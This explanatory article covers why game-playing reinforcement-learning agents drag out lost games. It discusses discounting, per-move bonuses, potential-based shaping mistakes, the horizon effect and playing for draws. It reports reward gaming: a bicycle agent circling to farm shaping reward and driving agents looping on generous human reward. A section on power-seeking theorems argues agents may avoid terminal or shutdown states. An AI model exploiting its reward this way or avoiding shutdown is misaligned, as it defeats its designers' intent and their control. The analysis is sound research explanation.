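# Game-playing agents that delay defeat: reward design and what the human opponent wants

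## How a game-playing agent is trained and what its reward measures

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or a video game. When they are losing, some agents choose moves that delay the end, even when another move would keep some chance of winning. The cause is often the reward, the number that the agent learned to maximize during training. A designer defines the reward before training starts, and small decisions, such as whether time counts or whether anything besides the result earns points, can determine how the agent plays in positions the designer never considered.

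Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error without being shown the right moves. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, that the learner has to try actions to find out which bring the most reward.

### Agent, policy and reward

The textbook's chapter on *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward, and the agent picks again. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) applies these terms to board games, where the state is the position on the board, an action is a move, and the reward is the score of the final position. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, such as the opponent and the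 code that computes the reward, even if the agent knows exactly how its reward is computed.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing moves, which gives each possible move in a position some probability. Training changes the policy. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, explains one common way to do this for an agent that plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. The agent plays, and for every move the training program compares the outcome, measured only by reward, with what the agent had predicted. Moves that did better than predicted become more probable and moves that did worse become less probable, with a cap on how far a single update can shift the policy.

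Sutton and Barto state the underlying assumption as a hypothesis that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. In their examples, a robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so escaping sooner gives it a higher total. A chess player gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They warn against rewarding a chess agent for intermediate achievements such as capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. They think the reward should express what the designer wants achieved and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it.

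### The return and the discount factor

An agent that maximised only its next reward would play chess very badly, because nearly every move earns zero. What it maximises instead is the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the game. Write r₁ for the reward after the agent's next move, r₂ for the reward after the move following that, and so on up to rₙ, the reward when the game ends. Then the return is

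G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step it comes after the next reward. If γ is 0.9 and r₃ is 1, for example, r₃ adds 0.81 to the return. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, while the timing of a reward makes no difference to the return when γ is 1.

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite in tasks that go on forever, as long as the individual rewards stay within bounds. Games end, so they mostly don't need discounting for this reason, and Plaat gives γ = 1 as the normal choice for two-player board games like chess. Straka reports that a smaller γ also makes learning easier but distorts play, because a losing agent then gains by stalling.

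The maze shows how much such a setting can matter. Suppose the designer drops the −1 per step and gives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with γ = 1. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe an agent that trains with this reward for a while without getting better at escaping, and they ask the student what went wrong. The natural answer is that the return is the same whether the agent escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. The designer wanted a fast escape, but an agent that always gets out eventually can't increase its return by getting out faster.

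### What a game's result measures

A terminal reward is given when the game ends. If it is the only reward and the discount factor γ is 1, the return from any position is just the result of the game. It doesn't measure how long the game took or what it was like to play.

Most two-player games are zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) defines its reward this way, giving +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser at the end of the game and no reward before then. This is a sensible description of the contest, but it includes the opponent in the agent's objective only as the side whose defeat is worth +1. A human opponent may want other things from the game, which this reward does not measure.

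*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games to study. It learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself, and the first games were random. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value estimate, which predicts the result on the scale from −1 to +1. After each game, training moves the value estimates for the game's positions towards the actual result. To choose a move, AlphaZero also searches ahead. It simulates many continuations from the current position, follows promising moves more often, and averages the value estimates at the positions it reaches. In a 100-game chess match, it lost no games to Stockfish, a conventional program that had won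 the 2016 computer championship, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

People often read a value estimate as a chance of winning, which is close enough where draws are rare. But the estimate is a forecast for a game between equals, because the training data contained only such games. Against a weaker player, the agent's chances may be better than an estimate near −1 indicates. If the result is the only reward and γ = 1, the estimate does not measure how many moves remain.

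### Why designers add shaping terms

A reward that comes only at the end of a game gives little information about any single move. Self-play games of the Generals.io agent lasted about 730 turns on average, and a turn can offer hundreds of legal moves, but each game produces only one reward. Straka points out that with γ = 1, every move in a won game gets the same credit, including the bad ones. Working out which moves earned the result is called the credit assignment problem. Learning is even harder early in training, because an agent that moves at random on a full-size Generals.io board almost never captures the enemy base and so has hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and his co-authors addressed this by starting the two bases two to six cells apart and widening the gap as the agent improved.

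The more usual remedy is a shaping term, which is any reward that a designer adds to the result of the game to speed up learning or steer the style of play. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) traces the technique to animal training and describes it as extra reward for progress towards a good solution. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives a formal statement in which the agent trains on the sum of the original reward and the shaping term, but the designer still judges it by the original reward alone. This works well as long as the same moves are best under both the sum and the original reward. Otherwise, the agent chooses its moves according to the sum.

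OpenAI trained an agent to win Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base, but also gave it many additional rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists them in a table. For a building, the agent receives two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the last third when it falls. The researchers subtracted the enemies' average reward from the reward of each hero (the character that one player controls), which kept the total zero-sum. They also rescaled rewards according to how long the game had been going. Without this, most of the reward would have come from the late stages, when heroes are much more powerful, and the agent would have learned too little about the opening.

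Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Bahrpeyma describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which rewards can be added without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each position a score and rewards the agent only for the change in score from one position to the next. Under stated conditions, this guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The Dota 2 rewards follow the method loosely, and according to the Dota 2 paper, the guarantee does not apply to them.

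How much a designer gains from reward shaping depends largely on computing power. An earlier Generals.io agent with shaping won 71.9% of its games against a version without it. In a controlled comparison for the newer agent, Straka and colleagues found that shaped runs led by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training (equivalent to scoring about 70%), but by only 90 after 48 hours. Their final agent trained far longer with only the game's result as its reward, and it came first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public ladder. *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026) reports something similar for the board game Othello. Adding a shaping score to AlphaZero's search slowed training slightly. The program learned consistently faster than plain AlphaZero only when Boeckx and Neyt also trained the network to predict that score, and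 this advantage shrank as the program searched more. Shaping is therefore often unnecessary with enough computing power, but designers with little of it have good reason to use shaping. Each shaping term they add gives the agent another way to earn reward besides winning.

### An agent with three bad choices

Picture an agent that stands badly in a game against a person. It is the agent's turn, and it has three choices, with moves counted from the present position:

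- The quick line loses for certain at move 5.
- The slow line loses for certain at move 50.
- The gamble ends the game at move 5. It wins with probability p and otherwise loses.

Under the rules of the game, the quick line and the slow line have the same result, but the slow line makes the opponent play 45 more moves of a game that is already over. A person in the agent's position might resign, but the agent in this example cannot. An opponent who would like to start another game might hope for the quick line. One who came for a contest might prefer the gamble, since it is the only choice that leaves the outcome open and gives them an attack to defend against. A learner who wants practice at finishing off won games might welcome the extra moves that others would find tedious. It is harder to imagine an opponent who hopes that the agent will turn down a real chance of winning in order to lose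 45 moves later.

Suppose the agent takes the slow line even though p is well above zero. In some tasks, holding out as long as possible is the goal. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that has to keep a hinged pole from falling over, with a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so the return counts the steps until failure. The designer of a game-playing agent, however, wanted it to win games. Nobody told it to waste the opponent's time or which moves to choose; it found its moves by trying them and adding up the reward. The 45 extra moves may therefore be worth something in the sum that the designer wrote down. Or they may be worth nothing, and the agent has misjudged the gamble or cannot tell a quick loss from a slow one.

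## What it means to prefer a later defeat, and what only looks like it

Take two lines of play that both lose for certain. If the longer one has the higher return, the reward contains a preference for late defeat. Write L(n) for the return from a certain loss at move n. The condition is then

L(m) > L(n) whenever m > n

The agent with three bad choices prefers a later defeat if L(50), the return from the slow line, is higher than L(5), the return from the quick line. The reward and the discount factor γ determine this preference, so a designer can check for it on paper before training. A trained agent may still not drag out its losses, because it may not have learned how. A designer also can't infer the preference from long losing games.

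The words "for certain" matter because a lost position loses only if the opponent plays correctly, and people make mistakes. Against a beginner, an agent may have a real chance of escaping in a long game and none in a short one. The longer line then has a higher return even if only the result counts, because it isn't a certain loss. A sensible human player would hold out for the same reason.

An agent that prefers a later defeat may give up a chance of winning. Suppose that a win is worth +1, the quick loss −1 and the slow loss −0.9. The gamble wins with probability p, so its expected return is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is lower than −0.9 when p is below 0.05, so an agent that maximises its expected return will turn down any winning chance smaller than one in twenty in order to lose later. If the gap between the two losses is bigger, the agent will turn down bigger chances. If there is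 no gap, 2p − 1 is above −1 for every p greater than zero, so the agent should gamble whenever it has any chance of winning.

A discount factor below 1 is enough to create such a gap, but long games can have several other causes, some of them unrelated to the reward.

### Indifference between a quick loss and a slow one

If the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end and γ = 1, L(5) and L(50) are both −1. The reward then gives the agent no reason to prefer one line over the other, so its choice depends on chance or habit.

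The clearest evidence comes from the winning side, in the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero-style agents that another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained on a 9×9 board. The main agent, playing Black, won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards up to that size. Black moves first and can always win with correct play, so MoHex did not lose these games through mistakes. In training, the winner of a game received +1 and the loser −1, with no discounting or any other term to encourage a fast finish.

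Lovering and colleagues work through a position in which Black is to move and has almost won. A move at cell B completes Black's chain and ends the game. A move at cell A forms a bridge, a pattern in which two empty cells each offer a way to connect. If White fills one, Black fills the other, so Black wins on the next turn whatever White does. The researchers ran the agent's search on this position 100 times, and in most runs it gave A a higher probability than B. MoHex would have played B, because its programmers hard-coded it to take the shortest connection.

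Lovering and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which values a slow win as much as a fast one. The immediate win has a value of 1, but the bridge also has a high value, so the search has little basis for choosing between them. In another position, from a game the agent played against itself, Black has three bridges and cannot be stopped. Six moves make progress towards finishing the chain, but the agent sometimes plays a different move that does nothing useful. Every available move has a value estimate above 0.99. The agent played on from this position 100 times and took more moves than necessary in 49 of those games.

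Judging by the researchers' other tests, the agent probably does see the faster win. In positions where it would lose unless it completed the right connection, it could win by the end of training with every connecting pattern they tested. When they removed the opponent's threat, so that slower moves also won, it chose the expected move less often. They also tested it on dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves there in about a quarter of the tests. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, may have done something similar in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, when commentators called its 167th move slack.

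The way these agents train can make a choice habitual. The search uses the network's move probabilities as well as its value estimates, and training adjusts those probabilities to match the search's own earlier choices. When the values are nearly equal, a move that the search happened to favour early on can keep its advantage, since playing it never leads to a worse result. An indifferent agent may therefore be quite consistent in one position, as the Hex agent was with its bridge, without any general tendency towards longer games.

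These experiments were about delayed wins. The same reward also makes all certain losses equal, so an agent would presumably be just as careless about how long it takes to lose. But indifference can't explain why an agent would turn down a good gamble. The bridge in Hex delayed Black's win by one turn without making it less likely, whereas the slow line gives up the agent's entire chance of winning, p. If p is 0.2, the gamble is worth −0.6 and either certain loss is worth −1, so an agent with accurate value estimates should notice the difference. If p is 0.005, the difference is only 0.01, and the Hex results suggest that an agent might well overlook it.

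### The horizon effect

Chess programs were making pointless moves that only delayed a loss long before programs learned from rewards. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the rule that stops a program's search and the way the program scores the positions where it stops. If a few delaying moves push a loss past the point where the search stops, the program scores the position as though the loss had been avoided.

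Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, goes through an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. White's bishop stands on a4, where a black pawn attacks it. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black pushes another pawn to c4 and traps it. The bishop is lost whatever White does, as any human player can see. The program looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Beyond that point it follows only captures, until there are no more worth making, and then counts the pieces. It reasons as follows:

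1. If White retreats to b3 at once, Black's pawn move to c4 falls within the three half-moves. The program sees that the bishop is lost.
2. If White first pushes a pawn to e5, it attacks a black knight. Should Black take the bishop, White takes the knight and the material is level.
3. Black does better to capture the pawn on e5. White then retreats the bishop to b3, and the three half-moves are used up.
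4. From here the program checks only captures, and none of them wins the bishop. Black's move to c4 is not a capture, so the program doesn't consider it.

By this count, White has lost a pawn and kept the bishop, so the program plays the pawn to e5. After Black captures it, the threat to the bishop is again within the program's search depth. The program then gives up a rook for a bishop, which pushes the fatal pawn move beyond that depth again. Programs of the period sometimes continued like this for five or six moves and turned a good position into a hopeless one.

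The program had no reward in the sense used for learning agents, so nothing rewarded it for lasting longer. It scored positions by counting material and a few other features. If its count had been right, giving up a pawn to save a bishop would have been a good trade. By contrast, an agent that prefers a later defeat would still choose it if it knew exactly when it would lose on each line of play, because losing later gives it a higher return.

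The effect depends on what a program's search can reach, as a trick that Friedel played on a commercial chess computer in 1983 shows. The computer had a winning position, but its knight was stuck in a corner next to Friedel's king. Taking the knight would have lost Friedel the game, so he moved his king one square away. The computer first considered the winning plan, but found that he could come back and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to delay the capture. It later gave up another, and the game was a draw. If the king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found that the knight was lost anyway, ignored it and won. In 2020, Friedel tried to recreate such mistakes by limiting a modern program to a thousandth of a second per move in a similar position, but it still won easily.

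Faster computers didn't remove the underlying problem, because a search that stops at any depth can miss a loss just beyond it. In a 1992 passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called it an unresolved defect of chess programs.

A similar effect could occur in an agent that learns. Suppose an AlphaZero-style search follows the quick line to its end and finds a loss, worth exactly −1. The slow line continues past the end of the search, so the agent relies on its value estimate there, which might be −0.97. The slow line now looks better by 0.03, although the reward makes the two lines equal. The same error would favour quick wins, since a win within the search is worth exactly +1 and a more distant one might be estimated at, say, 0.97. An agent like this would win fast and lose slowly, which is also what discounting produces. The effect may be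 weak in practice, though, since the Hex agent had this kind of reason to take its immediate win and usually preferred the bridge.

### Playing for a draw

Sometimes delay is good play. In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces, whose identities are hidden from the opponent, and try to capture the enemy's flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece's square, the two battle and at least one leaves the board. Online games end in a draw after 200 moves without a battle. A player who is behind but can keep their pieces out of reach can therefore avoid a likely loss by moving them back and forth until the game is drawn.

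Suppose that a draw is worth 0, as in chess, and that stalling leads to a draw with probability q and otherwise to a loss. The expected return from stalling is then q − 1. The gamble is still worth 2p − 1, so stalling is better whenever q is greater than 2p. With a 30% chance of a draw, for example, the agent should turn down a 10% chance of winning. This doesn't meet the definition of a preference for later defeat, because stalling is not a certain loss and the extra moves are worth something only because they may change the result. To an observer who didn't know about the draw rule, it would still look very much like one, because the agent refuses a real chance to win and shuffles its pieces instead.

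People have the same incentive under the same scoring. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their Stratego agent, Ataraxos, in a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85% with each draw counted as half a win. The researchers also paid Niemeijer a bonus of $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He gained as much by turning a loss into a draw as by turning a draw into a win, so it would be odd to call him a sore loser for trying to draw a losing game.

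### A general reluctance to end the game

A more abstract argument suggests that agents might put off the end of a game for almost any goal. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies instrumental convergence, the idea that some actions, such as earning money, are useful for a wide range of goals. The paper analyzes the best policy for a reward picked at random, and concludes that for most rewards, it is best to keep a game of tic-tac-toe going as long as possible.

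In their model, every state gets its own reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. For tic-tac-toe, the states are the board positions, and the opponent's replies are fixed. When the game ends, the agent stays in the final position forever and keeps collecting that position's reward. If γ is close to 1, the rewards along the way hardly matter by comparison, so the best policy is to reach the final position with the highest reward.

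Now suppose that one move ends the game immediately, while playing on keeps six other final positions within reach. If each of the seven is equally likely to have the highest reward, ending the game immediately is best for only one in seven of the possible rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, the share of rewards that favour a group of final positions equals the group's share of all the final positions within reach. In one small example, avoiding a particular dead end is best for 10/11 of rewards. The effect depends on γ and vanishes when γ = 0, because the agent then ignores later rewards.

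In a later version of the paper, the researchers dropped the random draw and instead considered every way of reassigning any given reward function's values among the states. When γ = 1, at least half of these rearrangements favour avoiding any given final state, as long as the agent can settle somewhere else. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for an example in which the agent can shut down or settle in one of three other states. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

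None of this shows what an agent does with a plain win-or-lose reward, which pays +1 for every final position in which the agent has won and −1 for every one in which it has lost. If the agent can win at tic-tac-toe now, no other final position can be worth more, however many there are. If it is certain to lose, all the final positions it can still reach are worth −1, so it is indifferent among them and gains nothing by keeping more of them open. The random rewards in the 2019 paper almost never produce such ties, because they come from a continuous range of values.

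The rearrangements don't help either. A rearranged win-or-lose reward might give +1 for some lost positions and −1 for some won ones, and no one who wants a good tic-tac-toe player would train it on that. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to using these theorems to predict how AI systems will behave. He argues that an agent maximises the reward it has, so we can learn little about how it does behave from how it would behave under a rearranged reward. It would take a further argument to show that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other rewards.

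Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the states. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most rewards favour entering the network, although hardly anything important has changed. The same problem arises in game programs. One programmer might record every defeat as a single state, "lost", while another records the full final board, which gives thousands of different defeat states. The share of rewards that favour playing on can differ between the two programs, even though the best moves under a win-or-lose reward are the same in both.

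Turner and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote in 2019 that without the assumption of identically distributed rewards they "could not prove much of interest", since a tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. They suspected that the tendency would also hold for more realistic goals, and it may for some. For instance, an agent whose reward depends on the exact arrangement of the final board could have good reason to keep playing until it finds a better one. When the reward depends only on who won, one can work out the best moves directly instead of guessing from a count over other rewards.

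### How to tell the causes apart

A single long game is weak evidence for any of these causes. The most informative experiment is to offer the agent a choice between the slow line and the gamble, and raise p until it switches. An indifferent agent with accurate value estimates should switch as soon as p is noticeably above zero. An agent that prefers a later defeat should keep choosing the slow line until p reaches the threshold that its reward implies. The experiment needs many positions, because habit can make an indifferent agent look consistent in any one of them.

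The table lists what to expect from four further tests. The experimenter can change search depth in a finished agent, but should retrain the agent for tests that alter γ or the draw rule, since it may otherwise keep behavior it learned under the old settings. An agent's behavior can have more than one cause. For example, an agent that wins fast and loses slowly may have a discounted reward, a search that stops too early, or both.

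| Cause of the long game | When the agent is winning | Changing γ | Searching deeper | Removing the draw rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for late defeat | Wins quickly if the cause is discounting; may drag out wins if it is a per-move bonus | At γ = 1, delay stops if discounting was the only cause | Delay remains | Delay remains |
| Indifference | Often wastes moves | Below 1, the agent has reason to win faster and lose more slowly | No consistent change | No change |
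| Horizon effect | May spoil a win to put off losing a piece | Delay remains at γ = 1 | Delay stops once the search reaches the loss | No change |
| Playing for a draw | Avoids stalling | Delay remains at γ = 1 | Delay remains if it really can save the game | Delay stops |
| General reluctance to end the game | Puts off wins too | Strongest near 1; fades as γ falls | Delay remains | Delay remains |

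## Which reward terms make a later defeat worth more

An agent's reward determines how likely a gamble must be to win before the agent prefers it to a slow loss, and a designer can easily calculate this threshold. In the example of the three bad choices, the quick line loses at move 5 and the slow line loses at move 50. The gamble ends at move 5, with probability p of a win and otherwise a loss. Discounting and per-move bonuses both make a losing agent turn down gambles it should take, but they have opposite effects on a winning agent.

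### Discounting

Suppose the only reward is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the discount factor γ is below 1, a loss at move n is worth −γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, the quick line, which loses at move 5, is worth −0.951, and the slow line, which loses at move 50, is worth −0.605. The 45 extra moves reduce the penalty by more than a third. These figures discount every move, including the next one. The formula for the return doesn't discount the next reward, so it gives values about 1% larger in magnitude, with the same thresholds.

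The gamble has an expected return of (2p − 1) × 0.951. This is better than −0.605 only if p is above about 18%, so the agent will turn down a one-in-six chance of winning in order to lose 45 moves later. Only the gap of 45 moves matters here, because the first five moves shrink all three returns equally. The agent should gamble when

p > (1 − γ⁴⁵)/2

| Discount factor γ | Loss at move 5 | Loss at move 50 | Gamble must win more often than |
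|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.774 | −0.077 | 45% |
| 0.99 | −0.951 | −0.605 | 18% |
| 0.999 | −0.995 | −0.951 | 2.2% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

The threshold stays below 50%, however small γ is, because delay can at best raise the value of a loss to zero, and a gamble with better than even odds is worth more than that.

Whether a given γ is close to 1 in practice depends on how often the agent acts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a learning system with γ = 0.99 that took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value. In a game of 730 turns, the average length in Generals.io self-play, γ = 0.99 per turn would make the final result worth less than a thousandth of its full value when viewed from the start.

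Discounting leaves the game zero-sum if both players use the same γ. When the game ends at move n, the winner's return is +γⁿ and the loser's is −γⁿ, so the winner loses whatever the loser gains by delay. A discounted agent therefore hurries when it is ahead, sometimes risking a game it could safely win. Suppose it can either win for certain at move 50 or launch an attack that wins or loses the game at move 5. At γ = 0.99, it will attack if the attack has more than an 82% chance of winning.

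The losing agent's delay also depends on a loss having a negative reward. If a win pays +1 and a loss pays 0, a loss is worth 0 whenever it comes, so the agent should gamble at any p above zero, even with discounting. But this reward makes the winning agent more reckless, because a failed attack now scores 0 instead of a negative number. The certain win at move 50 is still worth 0.605, so the agent accepts up to a 36% risk of losing to win sooner. Setting γ to 1 avoids both problems.

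### A bonus for every move

If γ is instead 1 and the agent receives a reward of 0.01 for every move until the game ends, the quick line is worth −1 + 0.05 = −0.95 and the slow line −1 + 0.50 = −0.50. The gamble also earns the bonus for five moves, so its expected return is 2p − 0.95, which beats the slow line only if p is above 22.5%.

Unlike with discounting, the value of a delayed loss has no upper limit here. A certain win at move 5 is worth 1.05 and a loss at move 206 is worth 1.06, so an agent that could hold out that long would get more reward by passing up the win.

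An agent with this bonus also drags out games that it is winning, since a win at move 50 gives a return of 1.50 and a win at move 5 only 1.05. If both players receive the bonus, their returns add up to 0.02 for every move played, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In self-play, two copies of the agent can both gain by moving their pieces back and forth. Neither copy has an incentive to finish the game, whereas a discounted agent that stalls trains against an opponent that does.

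Some designers reward game length directly because they want long resistance. A per-move bonus can also arise by accident, when a shaping term rewards how good a position is instead of how much it has improved. Suppose a designer wants an agent to take territory and gives it a reward of 0.02 times its share of the board on every move. An agent that holds half the board then receives 0.01 per move until the game ends, even if it never takes another square.

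Knox and Stone studied a version of this accident in which people supplied the reward. Trainers watched an agent and pressed keys to reward or punish it, and the agent learned to predict these judgements and used the predictions as its reward. People in this role tend to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments, one with Tetris and one with a driving task, 45 of 46 trainers did so overall. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game.

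Generous rewards can discourage an agent from reaching a goal that ends the task. If the agent can repeat a loop and collect more reward than punishment each time, the loop is worth more at γ = 1 than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. A γ slightly below 1 may not solve it. At γ = 0.99, a loop with an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may still exceed the reward for reaching the goal.

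The researchers first tested this on the driving task, with reward predictions learned from 19 trainers. At γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 sets of predictions got the worst possible score by failing to reach the goal within 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19 sets. The researchers watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five went in circles. The agents that failed usually collected more predicted reward than the ones that succeeded. However, the trainers had been teaching agents that considered only the next reward, and they might have trained a more farsighted agent differently.

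In a second experiment, each trainer directly trained an agent at one of five discount factors (γ), in a small maze where a simulated robot had to find water. Agents again did worse as γ rose. Of the 42 resulting sets of reward predictions, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers adapted by giving mostly punishment, and one at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect.

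Knox and Stone then changed the task so that it no longer ended when the robot reached the water. The robot went back to the start, and its return included the rewards that followed. With this change, the agents at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it often does in one that ends. The same reasoning explains why the game-playing agent delays defeat. Its bonus stops when the game ends, and its return doesn't include the next game, where it would start collecting the bonus again and have another chance to win.

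### A penalty for every move

If each move instead carries a reward of −0.01, the quick line is worth −1.05 and the slow line −1.50, so the agent chooses the quick loss over the slow one. This does no harm in the three-choice example, because the gamble is as short as the quick line and is worth more at any p above zero.

If the gamble takes 50 moves, however, its expected return is 2p − 1.50, which is better than the −1.05 from a fast loss only if p is above 22.5%. Below that, the agent chooses the fast loss to avoid the penalty of 0.01 per move. A bonus of the same size had the opposite effect, making the agent refuse a fast gamble in favour of a slow loss.

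A penalty works well in a maze whose only exit is the goal, because the agent can stop the penalties only by reaching it. In a game, the agent can also stop them by losing. Knox and Stone describe a similar problem in a version of their maze with a black pit closer to the start than the water. They argue that if a trainer gives only punishment, the best policy is likely to be to fall into the pit again and again. They inferred this from the layout of the maze and did not count agents that did it. The effect can also be useful, since a small penalty per move can teach an agent to resign.

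### Potential-based shaping

In potential-based shaping, Ng and colleagues call the score of a position s its potential, Φ(s). A move from s to s′ earns the agent the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards along a line of play. Write Φ₀ for the potential of the present position, Φ₁ for the next one, and so on to Φₙ, where the game ends. With discounting, the sum is

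(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

The second bracket subtracts the γΦ₁ that the first adds, and every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If Φₙ is 0, the sum is −Φ₀, which depends only on the agent's current state.

Suppose the present position has a potential of −0.4 because the agent is behind. The shaping then adds 0.4 to the return from the quick line, the slow line and the gamble alike, so it can't change how they rank. An agent that repeats positions gains nothing either, because by the end of the game it has lost any shaping reward it collected from the repetition.

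The shaping changes what a value estimate means. At γ = 1, a certain loss from this position has a return of −0.6 instead of −1, and a certain win has a return of 1.4. Anyone reading the agent's value estimate as a chance of winning first has to add the potential back.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward other than potential-based shaping can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.) At γ = 1, a designer can turn the per-move bonus into potential-based shaping by setting the potential to 0.01 times the number of moves played. The agent still receives 0.01 a move, but when the game ends, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses all the bonus it collected.

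The method leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, so it also preserves any faults in that reward. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 has a reason to stall even without shaping. Correct shaping changes all three returns by the same amount, so the threshold for the gamble stays at 18%.

### When the final potential is not zero

The proof needs Φₙ to be 0, which is easy to get wrong in code. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where Φₙ is not 0 and an agent can end a task in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

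The leftover term is γⁿΦₙ. It depends on where the game ends, which the agent's moves influence, and, if γ is below 1, on when it ends. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero, but that leaves over the potential of the second-to-last position instead. The potential itself has to be zero wherever a game stops, even if the game stops only because it reached a time limit. The same position can keep its ordinary potential in games that continue past it.

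A potential that never changes shows how this error can cause stalling. Let Φ be −1 in every position and γ be 0.99. Each move then pays

0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01

This is the per-move bonus from before. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, the last move gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.01. A longer game adds more of the small rewards but discounts the large one more heavily, and the total is 1 however long the game lasts. If the designer forgets to set the potential to zero, only the small rewards remain, and they add up to 0.049 over 5 moves and 0.395 over 50.

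Adding these amounts to the discounted losses gives −0.902 for the quick line and −0.210 for the slow line. The gap has doubled, and the gamble must now win about 36% of the time instead of 18%. With a constant potential of +1, the same mistake subtracts about 0.01 from the agent's reward each move. This almost exactly cancels its reason to stall, but also makes it hurry even more when it is winning.

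The potential usually measures how far the agent is ahead, so it is negative when the agent is losing. The mistake therefore tends to reward delay in the same positions where discounting already does. At γ = 1, the effect of a leftover potential does not depend on when the game ends, but it still distorts play. For example, an agent might turn down a gamble because refusing it means losing with more pieces on the board.

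### Shaping with more than one player

The original proof is about a single agent in a fixed environment. In a game, the opponent may be learning too, so there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. According to Grześ, their result covers players who all share one potential function, and Lu and colleagues independently proved it for players with different potentials. A game-playing agent needs the second result if each side's potential measures its own lead.

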